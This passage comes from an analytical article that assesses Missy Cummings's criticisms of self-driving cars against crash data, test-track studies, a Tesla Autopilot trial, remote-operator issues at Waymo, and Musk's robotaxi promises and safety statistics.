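Cummings also examined the cars' crash record herself. With Ben Bauchwitz of the research company Charles River Analytics, she studied Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, using California data from December 2021 to November 2023. Cummings and Bauchwitz published the work as *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), from a trucking magazine, gives these rates:

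| | Crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| Average human drivers | 224 |
| Waymo | About 1,000 |
| Ride-hail drivers | Nearly 1,400 |
| Cruise | Up to 3,000 |
| Zoox | Up to 4,000 |

Cummings told the magazine that Waymo was at best on par with ride-hail drivers, even when she gave it "a huge benefit of the doubt". She also warned that the rates were not statistically sound, and she concentrated on what had caused the crashes. The magazine explained the statistical problem by contrasting the cars' few million miles with the trillions that people drive each year. The precision of such a comparison depends mainly on the number of crashes in the smaller group, so the imbalance in miles matters less than it seems, and less than what the rates count.

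At the time, companies had to report almost any contact. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers report far less, and about half of their crashes are never reported to the police. The sixfold higher rate for ride-hail drivers also casts doubt on whether all these figures count the same kind of event.

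Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the reports. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, then removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving, which left 736 crashes. For each one, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. They accepted a judgment if at least two of the three researchers agreed, and settled the remaining cases by discussion. Only 22 percent of the crashes were police-reportable, even with the doubtful cases included.

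For Waymo's driverless cars, 372 crashes shrank to 64 over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were in 406 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles. The choice of threshold reverses the result:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per 100 million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes | 372 | 745 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable, including doubtful cases | 64 | 128 | 68% lower |
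| Clearly police-reportable only | 25 | 50 | 88% lower |

The first row is misleading because it counts scrapes for Waymo but only police-reported crashes for human drivers. It is also the row closest to Cummings's figure of 1,000.

A second problem with Cummings's human figure of 224 is that it seems to count crashes, so a two-car collision counts once. IIHS counted every vehicle in a crash, both for Waymo and for human drivers. Waymo warns against mixing the two measures. By its figures, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes. At an average of 1.8 vehicles per crash, Cummings's 224 would become 403, almost exactly the IIHS figure. The match may be partly luck, since the two figures cover different places, but it suggests that her human rate was too low for a fair comparison.

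Some of the difference may also be real improvement. Waymo had driven only about 10 million driverless miles by the end of 2023, and its crash rate fell by about a third in 2024, by the IIHS count.

### Why rear-end crashes look worse than they are

In nearly half of the roughly 200 driverless-car crashes Cummings studied, another vehicle had hit the driverless car from behind, about twice the share for human-driven cars. She blamed phantom braking and advised drivers not to follow a self-driving car at any distance. About half of the crashes involved software detecting objects that were not there, and only 10 percent involved software failing to detect a real one.

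The IIHS data also show a doubled share, but a lower rate per mile:

| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Share in which the vehicle was rear-ended | 20% | 11% |
| Rear-ended per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The bottom row is the product of the two above it. Waymo's cars avoid most other kinds of crash, and they run into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers do. Being rear-ended therefore makes up a larger share of a much smaller total, and that share can rise without the cars being rear-ended more often.

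The 40 percent reduction is uncertain. It is based on 13 crashes, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 65 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. According to Waymo's newer figures, which are based on more crashes, its cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, whether in front or behind, compared with about 169 expected for human drivers.

None of this rules out phantom braking. Waymo's cars could brake for no reason, cause some crashes that way and still be hit less often than human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars rarely hit the vehicle in front. Jang cautioned that abrupt braking could exaggerate this result by causing more drivers to hit the driverless cars from behind, though the data showed no sign of this. Crash reports cannot show how often the cars brake for no reason,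 because they leave out the cases where the driver behind stopped in time.

Her study's criticism of how the cars deal with people holds up better. Unexpected behavior by other road users caused nearly a third of the crashes. Some cars detected a vehicle backing out of a driveway but neither slowed down nor honked, and then hit it. A competent driver expects other people to make such mistakes. The IIHS found that Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes, but that finding, like legal fault, doesn't measure this weakness.

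### The limits of the safety figures

IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco comparison is rough because the human figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

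The study left out freeways, where Waymo did not yet carry passengers, and Waymo has driven more than four-fifths of its miles since the study ended. What a reasonable person would report is also a matter of judgment, and companies had blacked out parts of many reports. The injury figures favor Waymo because 31 of the 64 cars were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the cars were safer "on a limited scale".

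Waymo's own figures cover far more miles and show 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That percentage depends heavily on how Waymo estimates the human rate. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS found 1.27 for the wider region. Waymo adds crashes that people did not report and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, and Scanlon and colleagues cite research suggesting that Waymo's commercial service used streets with crash risks over 30 percent above the county average. Still, Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90 percent below its benchmark but about half the IIHS rate, so it is much more certain that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than how many fewer they have.

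Waymo's comparison also includes all human drivers, even drunk and distracted ones, and does not adjust for time of day. It shows that the cars are safer than human drivers as a whole, but not that they are as safe as an alert, sober driver. In 2018, however, Cummings said she would be satisfied with cars that were reliably 10 percent safer than human drivers, and Waymo appears to have comfortably passed that mark within its operating areas.

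### Whether remote staff make the cars less than self-driving

Cummings made a different argument in September 2026, telling Physics Today that there is "no such thing as truly self-driving cars", because remote operators are "babysitting" all of them. She cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped because, she said, they were waiting to hear from those operators.

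The power cut knocked out traffic signals and mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 cars in the city stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended service that Saturday evening, and tow trucks spent hours removing cars before service resumed on Sunday afternoon. In an earthquake or fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency crews.

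Waymo's explanation, which Gizmodo quoted, partly supports Cummings. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer. Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo said it had designed the checks when its fleet was smaller, and it began updating the cars to act more decisively in a power cut.

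When a Waymo car requests help, remote staff provide information, such as which lane is open or whether a road is closed. The software continues to do the driving, and the staff don't normally steer. Tangermann (2026) reported in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* that some of these workers are in the Philippines. Waymo replies to critics that remote assistance has been part of the design from the beginning and has helped it expand safely. It also says an outside audit found its cars autonomous by industry standards.

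Waymo has the better case on the definition of Level 4, which requires that no human supervise the driving. Answering a car's occasional request for help is different from watching the road for it. "Babysitting" suggests constant attention, which would be closer to Level 2. But Cummings is right that the service depends on people. Even a car that can cross thousands of dark junctions alone blocks the street if it stops at the next one and nobody answers its request. She and Koopman both told Insurance Journal that companies should need additional permits as their fleets grow, which is sensible because the problem gets worse with scale.

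Her original forecast did not include this argument. In 2021 she called Waymo's service a robotaxi service while discussing its remote staff. If remote help disqualifies a car, Waymo's service did not count in 2021 either, and no amount of growth could have proved her forecast wrong.

In 2021, Cummings forecast that remote staff might cost too much for robotaxis to make money. Waymo's growth doesn't show whether she was right, particularly as the company took on $5 billion of debt in 2026 to help pay for expansion. Knowing how many cars each remote worker can handle would help. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA), records that city supervisors asked Waymo for the ratio of remote staff to cars at a hearing on the power cut, but the company declined to give it.

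## How the forecasts compare with Tesla's Autopilot and robotaxis

Consumer Watchdog's *Robotics Expert* quotes Cummings telling the Senate committee in March 2016 that "there is no question that someone is going to die using this technology". Less than eight weeks later, on May 7, Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla Model S hit the side of a truck that was turning across the highway. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, was on, and neither Brown nor the car braked.

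Her warning was correct, but it was a safe one to make because someone will eventually die using any driving system if enough people use it. One death doesn't show whether the system causes more deaths than it prevents. The hearing was also about self-driving cars, while Brown's car had only Level 2 driver assistance.

Brown's death is better evidence for Cummings's research on attention. Federal crash investigators found that his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he used Autopilot. They blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and Brown for relying too much on the system, and criticized Tesla for letting him use it on a road it was not designed for. NHTSA found no defect.

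### Why drivers stop watching

Cummings describes three ways that driver assistance can make a person drive worse. The one best known from aviation is mode confusion. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) define it as a mismatch between what the system is doing and what the driver believes it is doing. For example, a driver may think the car is still steering when it has handed back control. Bauchwitz and Cummings said that Tesla's name for an enhanced version of Autopilot, "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), had caused such confusion.

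Attention also falls when there is little to do. In an experiment Cummings described to Physics Today, people drove a simulator for four hours while her team measured their brain activity. It dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even though they were doing the driving themselves. Drivers can therefore lose attention without automation, but automation also removes the steering and speed control that would otherwise keep them partly occupied.

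Finally, people may take more risks because the car seems safer. A driver who has watched it brake correctly a hundred times has some reason to pick up a phone. This danger arises with a fairly good system but not with a bad one, because nobody trusts a bad one.

### Three Model 3s

Bauchwitz and Cummings tested how well Teslas deal with an inattentive driver. In March 2020 they took three 2018 Model 3s from a car-sharing service in North Carolina and drove them on a highway and a closed track. On the highway, the test driver let go of the wheel at 70 mph and touched it only when the car displayed a prompt to do so. Tesla's documentation implied a prompt about every 25 seconds at that speed. The average interval was just over 30 seconds, long enough for the car to travel more than half a mile.

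On the track, the cars approached a simulated construction site at 25 mph. Traffic cones blocked their lane, and a yellow line directed them out of it.

| Test | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: hands-free cycles that ended normally | 61 of 62 | 15 of 23 | 61 of 64 |
| Highway: cycles that ended in unsafe driving | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Construction site: runs that avoided the cones | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
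| Construction site: runs with an alert | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Car 2 did worst. It failed to steer around the cones in all ten runs, and in seven of them it gave no alert before the test driver had to step in. Tesla did not design Autopilot for construction sites, but drivers could still turn it on there.

The cars did worse at detecting a simple drift out of the lane than in what looked like the hardest test, in which the lane markings disappeared before two sharp curves and the driver ignored every request to take over. Bauchwitz and Cummings concluded that performance varied even within a single car, and that software updates might introduce hidden problems.

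The study shows that cars of the same model can behave very differently, but not how common cars like Car 2 are. Repeating a test ten times on one car gives good information about that car, but the study tested only three cars, and one might have had a badly adjusted camera.

### A pedestrian at 40 miles per hour

In September 2026, Cummings told Physics Today that she had recently driven cars at 40 mph toward an inflatable dummy on a test track "a couple hundred times". She said that one driver assistance system on the market, which she did not name, could not reliably detect a pedestrian.

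The closest match among her published work is *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang, 2022), which is older than "recently" suggests. They tested three cars of each of two 2021 models. An operator used a rope to pull a six-foot inflatable figure in a shirt and jeans across the track, timed so that it would just clear the car's path even if the car did not brake. Conditions were ideal, with a high sun and a dark figure. The paper calls the models Model A and Model B and does not name their makers.

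| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 120 | 123 |
| Pedestrian detected | 0 | 122 |
| Automatic braking | 0 | 103 |
| Automatic acceleration near the pedestrian | 0 | 3 |

Model A, the system that failed, was probably not a Tesla. Model B showed its alerts on a central screen and had a feature called Obstacle-Aware Acceleration, the name Tesla uses. If Model B was a Tesla, the test results partly favor Tesla. But one of the three Model B cars usually detected the pedestrian about 100 feet later than the other two, and each of the three accelerated once when it should not have. Cummings and her colleagues argued that Model B's drivers might be more likely to be caught by surprise, because Model A's drivers would never have learned to trust their system.

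Newer systems do better. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that the cars it tested avoided a pedestrian in 60 percent of nighttime runs, up from none in 2019, although results differed by model. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that a Tesla using FSD passed all ten test cases at Mcity, a test track in Michigan. Each case involved either a car turning left or a child-sized dummy crossing away from a crosswalk.

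Ten passes are encouraging but too few to show that the system is reliable. A system that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6 percent of the time. The Tesla was also driving at only 20 mph, and a car needs about four times the distance to stop from 40 mph.

### Her rule for hands-free driving

Cummings would allow Level 2 cars only if drivers kept their hands on the wheel, and would not allow Level 3 cars at all. She would apply these rules to every manufacturer. In a 2023 interview with George Mason University, she named Ford and General Motors along with Tesla, and called the Tesla "a great car except for this bad Autopilot".

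Cummings's objection to Level 3 follows from the takeover times that Google's Chris Urmson reported to the Senate. A driver who needs 17 seconds to take back control at 70 mph will travel a third of a mile before doing so. The case against hands-free Level 2 has gained support since then. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes in which Ford Mustangs using Ford's hands-free system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. The board's head said in March 2026 that such systems don't improve safety, according to George Mason University's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* (2026).

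Hands on the wheel are a poor measure of attention. Brown's car told him to hold the wheel, and a driver can hold it firmly enough for a steering sensor to detect while looking at a phone. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures attention more directly, so a rule about hands on the wheel would need to require one too.

### Musk's objection and her work at NHTSA

When news of Cummings's appointment to NHTSA came out in October 2021, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that her record was "extremely biased against Tesla". Tesla supporters petitioned against her, and she received threats. The supporters' more specific complaint was that she sat on the board of Veoneer, which supplied sensors for driver assistance. She gave up the seat to take the job.

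At the agency, she read the crash reports that companies filed under the Standing General Order. In *Missy Cummings*, a Center for Auto Safety podcast recorded in early 2025, she said these reports gave NHTSA its first evidence of phantom braking in self-driving cars as well as in Teslas.

Tesla owners had already complained about phantom braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints, and the total reached 758 within a few months. That is about one complaint for every 550 cars. This doesn't measure how often phantom braking happens, since most owners never write to NHTSA and some cars do it repeatedly. In November 2022 a Tesla braked suddenly in a tunnel on San Francisco's Bay Bridge, causing an eight-car pileup. Its driver said FSD was on.

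### Her testimony against Tesla

Cummings has also been an expert witness against Tesla. She testified in July 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal trial in Miami, and had served in at least two other Autopilot lawsuits, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Autopilot Misuse Went Unchecked by Tesla, Expert Claims*. The Miami case concerned a 2019 crash in which George McGee, using Autopilot in a Model S, reached for a dropped phone and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it.

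Cummings told the jury that Autopilot was "defective" and did too little to keep drivers attentive, according to Local 10's *Expert calls Tesla Autopilot 'defective' in Miami federal trial* (2025). She also criticized Tesla for not blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, where other carmakers blocked their own systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025). Under cross-examination, she conceded that the driver, McGee, might have braked in response to the car's alert. He braked 0.55 seconds before impact, and she thought he reacted too slowly for her to be sure that the alert was the reason, according to The Star's *Tesla spars in court over Autopilot alert two seconds before crash* (2025). Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

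The jury divided the blame between McGee and Tesla. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, puts the award against Tesla at more than $240 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Cummings had predicted in the podcast that a trial would go badly for Tesla or Waymo once a jury saw the company's internal data. She was right, though she contributed to the verdict as a witness.

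Expert witnesses are normally paid, and the side that hires them expects useful testimony, so Cummings's opinions on whether Autopilot is defective deserve more caution than her measurements. This isn't a reason to dismiss the measurements, because the federal government partly funded the track tests, she published the methods and counts, and the pedestrian test probably showed a Tesla outperforming its rival. Musk's complaint also came almost four years before she testified in Miami.

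### Musk's promises

Tesla's public claims began to run ahead of its cars in 2016. That year it released a video with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was doing nothing and "The car is driving itself." Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the footage turned out to be staged. Musk also gave dates:

| Promise made | What Musk promised | What followed |
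|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | New Teslas have all the hardware for full self-driving, and one will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No drive by the deadline, and the cars needed new computers |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None |
| January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin without supervision in June 2025 | Rides began on June 22, with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat |
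| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population by the end of 2025, if regulators agreed | Service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with staff in the cars |

Cummings was far more accurate than Musk about these dates. In 2018, when Musk was still promising self-driving within a year or two, she doubted it would arrive within five years.

Cummings was too pessimistic about Tesla in the 2025 podcast. She said Tesla wasn't selling a self-driving car because the technology didn't work and never would, not because a federal rule prevented it. A year later, in January 2026, Tesla began carrying some passengers in Austin with no employee in the car. By June, InsideEVs' *Who's Winning The Robotaxi Race?* (2026) was describing a "truly driverless service". She may still be right about the cars Tesla's customers already own, but Tesla can now operate cars without a driver in at least some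 places.

### Tesla in late 2026

Tesla's robotaxi fleet is still much smaller than Waymo's. In October, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported NHTSA's estimate of about 1,000 vehicles, roughly a quarter of Waymo's fleet that month. The estimate doesn't show how many rides took place with nobody from Tesla on board. NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that the cars sped in active school zones, but it had not yet decided whether to investigate.

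In early December, the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI reported in *Self-driving & robotaxis* that Musk had told shareholders a Miami service would start soon. He also said that Cybercabs, Tesla's $30,000 cars without a steering wheel or pedals, get stuck and that staff then drive them remotely. Tesla also sells the Cybercab to individuals, but Musk said sales were slow because it has no controls.

Remote driving gives Cummings a stronger argument against Tesla than she has against Waymo, whose remote staff don't normally steer. She said in the podcast that driving over mobile phone networks was a non-starter because of signal delays. The danger increases with speed, because during a half-second delay a car travels less than four feet at 5 mph but almost 30 feet at 40 mph.

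Owners of older Teslas have the clearest reason to complain. In January 2025 Musk admitted that Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computer in cars whose owners had bought FSD. At the December 2026 meeting, he said that a flaw in the chip cut its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can move data, to an eighth of the newer computer's. Tesla had intended about a third. About 4 million cars have the chip.

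This flaw supports her conclusion but not her reasoning. She blamed the brittleness of computer vision, whereas a chip that moves data too slowly is an ordinary engineering problem that a new computer can fix.

Customers' cars also continue to crash with driver assistance on. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) described a Model Y that left an interstate in Missouri. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) covered a crash in which a Tesla killed a man after crossing the median of Route 55. In both cases, Tesla's data showed that the system was engaged, and the company withheld details. The data do not establish that the system caused either crash.

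NHTSA has repeatedly intervened. Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars in December 2023 because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, which was Cummings's complaint. In October 2025 the agency began investigating about 2.9 million cars over reports that FSD had run red lights and entered the wrong lane. *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) reported a study in which FSD exceeded speed limits and misread road signs.

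### Tesla's best reply

Tesla can answer that its system is already more general than Waymo's, because FSD works on roads across the country without a company first mapping each city in detail. Around the start of 2026, a Tesla owner reported crossing the United States, about 2,700 miles, without having to take over. If the report is accurate, a Tesla has made a much longer trip than the ride to Las Vegas that Cummings said in 2018 was 15 to 20 years away.

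But the passenger in Cummings's forecast was in the back seat, while this owner was supervising the car. The trip is also weak evidence about rare failures. By the same 3/*n* calculation used for deaths, 2,700 miles without a takeover is compatible with needing one every 900 miles, or about 15 a year for an ordinary driver. Human drivers in Waymo's areas go almost 250,000 miles between police-reported crashes, and a car with nobody watching has to cover that distance without anyone taking over.

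Tesla also cites its safety record in reply. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, about one-ninth the national average rate of one per 702,000 miles. Teslas driven without Autopilot also did better than the national average, at one crash per 993,000 miles, which suggests that newer cars, or the people who buy them, account for part of the difference.

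Road type probably accounts for more of the difference. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose a driver crashes once every 5 million miles on highways and once every 700,000 miles in town, with or without Autopilot. If the driver always uses Autopilot on highways and never in town, Autopilot will appear about seven times safer than manual driving even though it prevented no crashes. Tesla also counts mainly crashes severe enough to set off airbags or other restraints, while the national figure uses a broader definition.

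Even a fair comparison using Tesla's Autopilot figures would measure a person and a machine driving together. If the person prevents the machine's worst mistakes, the two can be very safe together even if the machine alone is not. The figures could be evidence that Autopilot is safe as driver assistance, but they can't show that it is ready to drive without a person watching. Miles with nobody in the driver's seat would test that, and Tesla has far fewer of them than Waymo.
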